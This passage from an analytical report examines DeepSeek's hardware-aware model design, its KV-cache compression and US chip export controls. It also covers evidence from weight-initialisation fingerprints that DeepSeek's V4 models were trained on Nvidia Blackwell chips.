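A 50 GB/s InfiniBand card can keep up with an H800 running at 0.31 quadrillion operations a second, far below the chip's FP8 peak of about 1.98 quadrillion. V3's GPUs averaged about 0.39 quadrillion in practice, so even at a realistic speed an H800 cluster would benefit from a routing rule that reduces network traffic. On a GB200, with 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the same calculation gives 5.5 quadrillion, nearly three times the H800's peak. NVLink joins 72 GPUs in such a machine, so traffic among them never crosses a slower network, and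 node-limited routing would restrict the router without any benefit.

Faster links would therefore explain why DeepSeek dropped the rule, but dropping it doesn't prove that DeepSeek had them, and the chips it used for V4 are in dispute. The software had also improved. V4 divides the experts into small groups called waves and starts computing each wave as soon as its tokens arrive, while the next wave's tokens are still in transit. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this overlap made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without it. V4 also sends each token to six routed experts instead of eight.

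DeepSeek replaced MLA but kept the goal of a small KV cache, since that helps on any hardware. Two new methods compress the cache across tokens as well as within them. One merges every four tokens into a single entry and lets a new token attend to only the most relevant entries, at most 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and lets a new token attend to all the entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the arithmetic per new token that V3.2, an updated V3, needs.

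V4-Flash also shows that savings can come from outside hardware design. Its 13 billion active weights and 32 trillion training tokens imply about a quarter less arithmetic than V3's run, excluding attention. Yet its base model beats V3.2's on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek reports. *DeepSeek-V4* credits better data and training methods along with the architecture, and gives no way to separate their effects. The larger V4-Pro needed about three times V3's arithmetic by the same estimate, so DeepSeek used part of its efficiency gains to train a bigger model. V4's training was also less smooth than V3's, which needed no rollbacks. Sudden jumps in error meant the engineers had to add an automatic system that rolled the run back a short way and changed how the model chose experts.

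### Why 890 bytes is not comparable with 70,272

In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights in its main network. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the model's cache as 890 bytes per token. V3's figure is 70,272. The cache did shrink, but the two figures measure different things, so the 79-fold ratio between them is not a reliable measure of the reduction.

Only four of V4.1-Flash's 40 layers store their own long-range cache, and the others reuse those four caches. Three of the four layers merge every two tokens into one entry, so the four store 2.5 entries per token in total. Each entry has 512 numbers for attention and 128 for an index that finds relevant entries. That makes 1,600 numbers per token, compared with 35,136 in V3. At four bits each, the 1,600 numbers take 800 bytes, and scaling factors add 90 more. V3's size in bytes assumes 16 bits per number.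 V4.1-Flash therefore stores 22 times fewer numbers, and the rest of the 79-fold difference in size comes from using fewer bits, which DeepSeek could partly have done with V3's cache too.

The 890 bytes also exclude a second cache. Every layer keeps separate, uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, stored in 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding. Based on the published dimensions, this cache takes about 2.6 MB per conversation, regardless of length. That is negligible beside the main cache's 890 MB in a million-token conversation, but it exceeds the main cache in conversations of fewer than about 3,000 tokens.

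### What DeepSeek asked chip makers for

V3's engineers also wanted the hardware to change, so that later models would need fewer workarounds. Zhao and colleagues list their requests in detail, and these are the main ones:

| Request | What it would save | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More precise addition inside the tensor cores | Accuracy lost in FP8, and the work of adding elsewhere | Zhao and colleagues name no chip that offers it |
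| Built-in scaling for small groups of numbers | Moving partial sums out of the tensor cores | Nvidia's Blackwell has it |
| A single system for scale-up and scale-out traffic, with its own processor | Up to 20 GPU cores that manage messages | New standards such as UALink and Ultra Ethernet go part of the way |
| Network cards that connect to several planes | Detours through another GPU's card | Nvidia's ConnectX-8 supports four planes, half as many as V3's network has |

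DeepSeek can't take credit for the clearest success, Blackwell's scaling. Zhao and colleagues cite it as an existing example, so Nvidia had built it before they published their request for the feature. Nvidia's decision to build it into its chips does support their diagnosis.

By 2026 the requests had changed. Zhao and colleagues had stressed how much faster a model could answer over 900 GB/s links, but *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip makers to stop adding bandwidth once a chip meets the balance rule, because more would take up silicon and bring little benefit. It asks for more electrical power, since software that keeps the processors, memory and network busy at once can push a chip to its power limit and force it to slow down. It also asks for faster signals between GPUs, so that a GPU can send data as soon as the data is ready instead of waiting for the receiver to fetch it.

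DeepSeek had also begun to design for several kinds of chip. For V4.1-Flash's index, its engineers chose a standard 4-bit format that many chips support, although other formats were more accurate in their tests. They used a more accurate format for the main cache. Software expands the cached numbers before the attention calculation, so the chip doesn't need to multiply them directly in that format. DeepSeek had fitted V3's design much more closely to the strengths and weaknesses of one Nvidia chip.

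## What does the case imply for export controls?

Both opponents and supporters of the US export controls can cite DeepSeek. Opponents argue that efficient engineering defeats the controls, or even that the controls backfire by forcing Chinese companies to innovate. The University of Virginia's study attributes some of DeepSeek's inventiveness to outside constraints. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warns that the controls encourage China to develop competing chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but V3 gives the argument some support. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls, yet the model is at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B and took an eleventh of the GPU-hours to train.

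Supporters of the controls can reply that the chip shortage is real and holds DeepSeek back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Zhao and colleagues blame "policy and regulatory constraints" for keeping V3's network at about 2,000 GPUs. On this view, co-design is one of the burdens the shortage imposes. DeepSeek's engineers gave up as much as 15% of each GPU's cores to manage traffic, and restricted which experts a token could use, partly because their links were slow. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomes new rules on renting chips abroad but wants the controls tightened further.

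### V3 overcame a limit on links

V3 is weak evidence about the controls now in force. It was trained on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the training involved no evasion. The 2022 rule also left the chip's arithmetic speed intact and slowed only its links to other chips, which is the kind of limit that clever design can offset. V3's GPUs did about as much useful arithmetic per second as Meta's H100s, which had full-speed links.

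DeepSeek's use of message scheduling to work around slow links counts against the 2022 rule, but the government stopped using link speed as a test a year later. The rules now restrict arithmetic performance, and better scheduling can't make a chip do more arithmetic than it is capable of. A developer can only reduce the amount of arithmetic a model needs. V3 did this with a mixture of experts, which accounts for nearly all of its saving over Llama and works just as well for American companies.

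Export controls spurred only part of DeepSeek's efficiency work. Its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster predates them. DeepSeek did adopt node-limited routing and avoid tensor parallelism in response to the H800, but these choices mostly recovered speed it would have lost to the chip's slow links.

Greater efficiency can leave a rival's lead unchanged. If one developer has 100 units of computing power and another has 10, a method that makes every unit four times as productive still leaves the first with a tenfold advantage.

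| Effective computing power | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Both use the method | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the smaller developer uses it | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

If both use the method, the larger developer is still ten times ahead. But suppose training a model that can find serious software flaws takes 40 units. The method then lets the smaller developer train such a model for the first time.

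The implications for export controls depend on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, efficiency gains that everyone shares do little harm, and DeepSeek shares most of its gains by publishing them. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of China, efficiency gains from anywhere in the world shorten the delay that the controls can cause. After both sides have the capability, their relative compute still matters because it affects how many copies of a model each can run.

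### How far behind is V4?

If chips matter as much as supporters of the controls believe, DeepSeek should lag behind American companies, and it says it does. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek infers from this that it trails the leading models by about three to six months.

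The estimate covers only reasoning. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, V4-Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, writes in *DeepSeek V4* (2026) that the lag "feels further" than three to six months, though this is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

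DeepSeek's lag would be surprisingly short even if it were somewhat longer than three to six months. If the computation needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, an estimate that Patel and colleagues cite, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be a year behind, and one with a tenth would be about 20 months behind. A lag of three to six months corresponds to 50% to 70% of the leader's computing power. DeepSeek probably has much less, since its largest competitors have clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This calculation is crude, because nobody uses a whole cluster for one final training run, but it suggests that DeepSeek's own computing power can't explain why it is so close behind.

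DeepSeek may use its chips better than its rivals, or the benchmarks may make V4 look closer to rival models than it is. Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek does this openly with its own models. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained V4 to imitate them.

The dispute is over distillation from American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation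 as a standard technique.

Distillation from American models could explain some of V3's quality, but not why it used so few operations per token. If the US official is right, V4's short lag is weak evidence of how well DeepSeek designs models for its hardware, and tighter chip rules would not stop the copying. DeepSeek would also depend on American companies to keep producing models worth copying.

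### Evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had better chips than the rules allow. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which require a licence to export to China. According to the report, the chips reached China after smugglers dismantled them overseas.

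In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, presented technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method uses only DeepSeek's published weights.

Before training starts, software sets a model's weights to random-looking numbers. A generator computes them from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same result. To save time, a GPU splits the job among many threads that run in parallel. In simplified form, each thread produces its own series of numbers and places them at regular intervals through the weights, with the interval equal to the number of threads. On an H800, the first thread fills weight 1, then weight 270,337. On a B200, which has more threads, it fills weight 1, then weight 303,105. The starting weights therefore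 depend on the chip as well as the seed.

*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the counts for each kind of chip. Each of a GPU's processor cores runs 2,048 threads.

| Chips | Processor cores | Threads | Matching DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

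Training changes most of the weights but doesn't erase every trace of where they started. Some weights hardly move, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text. Others keep a faint statistical relationship to their first values. The researchers tried many seeds and thread counts, picked the combination that best reproduced these traces, and checked it on weights they had left out of the search.

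Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some were bound to match by accident. It calculated that the best accidental match should stand about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. For the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched the GB200 that Nvidia says it used.

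The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash, because the researchers reproduced its pattern on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out the only alternative they had identified. That alternative was AMD's MI300X, which can produce the same patterns if its operator switches on exactly 148 or 152 of its processing units. AMD and Nvidia chips perform one of the calculations slightly differently, and Owen reports that, of 377 weights where this made a difference, V4-Flash matched Nvidia in 363 and AMD in none. The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but the researchers consider AMD very unlikely there because DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster in an odd way. AMD's chip also requires a licence for export to China, so the finding would be almost as awkward if DeepSeek had used it.

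DeepSeek's decision to drop node-limited routing in V4 also fits the finding, but only weakly, since better software could explain it too.

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwell chips the two training runs would have needed. It multiplied the number of active weights by the number of training tokens and by six, then divided the result by the number of operations one chip can do at 35% utilisation over the assumed length of the run.

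| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, six to eight weeks | 1,000–1,500 GPUs | 250–4,500 |
| V4-Pro, two to three months | 2,000–2,500 GPUs | 750–6,000 |

The same method gives 2,000–2,500 GPUs for V3, which fits the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the ranges for V4 are wide because DeepSeek has not published how long its runs took. At the study's assumed price of about $70,000 per GPU, V4-Pro's cluster would have cost $140–175 million.

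All these numbers assume that the chips that created the starting weights also did the training. The fingerprint can't prove that, because an engineer could quickly create a model's weights on one machine and train it on another. It would be odd to obtain restricted chips only to create starting weights, so training on Blackwell seems more likely, but DeepSeek could have used a mixture of chips.

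The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were or whether DeepSeek got access to them by smuggling, renting or some other means. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, pointed out that the controls restricted where a chip went, not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to a data centre in Malaysia. The legal status of such rentals is in dispute, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the government's recent statements about past rentals as contestable.

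In 2025, DeepSeek did not respond to The Information's request for comment, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". That was almost a year before the fingerprint study. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

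### Why V4 is a poor test

If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell, neither V4's quality nor its lag is good evidence of what co-design achieves without restricted chips, because a V4 trained on older hardware might have come later or been smaller.

DeepSeek may not have needed Blackwell to train V4. Leaving out attention, V4-Flash took about three-quarters as much arithmetic as V3, so V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained it in about six weeks at the speed the cluster reached with V3. V4-Pro took about three times as much arithmetic as V3, so training it on that cluster would have taken more than five months. With all of the roughly 10,000 H800s in Patel and colleagues' estimate, and no loss of efficiency, it would have taken about a month.

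These figures exclude failed runs, experiments and the chips needed to serve users. They suggest that newer chips made V4-Pro quicker to train and left older ones free for other work. A delay of a few months matters much more if the aim is to preserve a lead of about that length than if it is to stop DeepSeek from ever building such a model.

Other Chinese companies may offer cleaner tests. Unemployment Labs found that the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others still matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and the researchers found no Nvidia fingerprint in it. But a Hopper match doesn't prove a company followed the rules, because the method can't distinguish the H800 from the H100, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China without a licence.

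### The move to Huawei

US controls on Nvidia's exports would be largely irrelevant if Chinese chips could fully replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek has taken some steps towards using the Ascend chips made by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. It tested V4's communication software on them, and in September 2026 it released software for Ascend. A Huawei-led team has post-trained V4 on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on the Ascend 950 in 2027.

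Running a finished model is the easiest of these tasks. An operator can divide users among separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Slower chips make answers slower or more expensive, but buying more chips can partly make up for that.

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is harder. Thousands of chips must work on the same model for weeks and repeatedly combine their results. One faulty chip can hold up all the others, and small numerical errors can ruin a run. V4's training was unstable enough that DeepSeek had to add a system for rolling it back. An unfamiliar chip with less mature software would make these problems harder to diagnose.

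Post-training is less demanding than pre-training, since much of it can be generating and scoring answers. It accounted for only 0.2% of V3's reported GPU-hours, although newer models generally need more post-training. So the work on 1,000 Ascend chips is a step beyond serving users, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek can pre-train a leading model on Huawei hardware.

There is little public evidence that DeepSeek has pre-trained models on Ascend. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, examined the disclosed training hardware of the 4,000 most downloaded models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that DeepSeek was widely reported to be training on Ascend but had not disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports. Among notable developers, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Ascend.

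Huang's warning that controls help Chinese chip makers could still prove right. If V5 is competitive and DeepSeek pre-trains it on the Ascend 950, Washington will have lost some of its influence over DeepSeek, and Nvidia will have lost sales. But the fingerprint study suggests that, for V4, DeepSeek still preferred Nvidia's chips enough to take the legal and political risk of using them.

### The rule of November 2026

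US policy both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. This made it possible to sell the H200, a Hopper chip, to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. China Money Network reports that US conditions complicated the shipments and that Beijing was hesitant to buy.

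In November the government turned to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the purpose is to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

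- Suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- "Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million, counted across data centres that operate as a linked whole.
- Data centres that already provided this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible export restrictions.
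- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

An H800 scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take about 760 of them, or fewer Blackwell chips. The cluster used to train V3 scores about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. The rule would therefore cover a rented cluster of the size DeepSeek has used for its main models. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from separate data centres, but this would be more useful for experiments and serving users than for pre-training.

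If DeepSeek rented its Blackwell chips, the rule could cut off its supply. If it smuggled them, the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia might help, but their effect would depend on enforcement. McGuire says Huang's testimony left open how many chips had been diverted to China, and adds that American law still doesn't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms located in the United States. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year to strengthen the controls. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Blackwell sales to China restricted for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, which matters because Huawei can replace Nvidia only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips.
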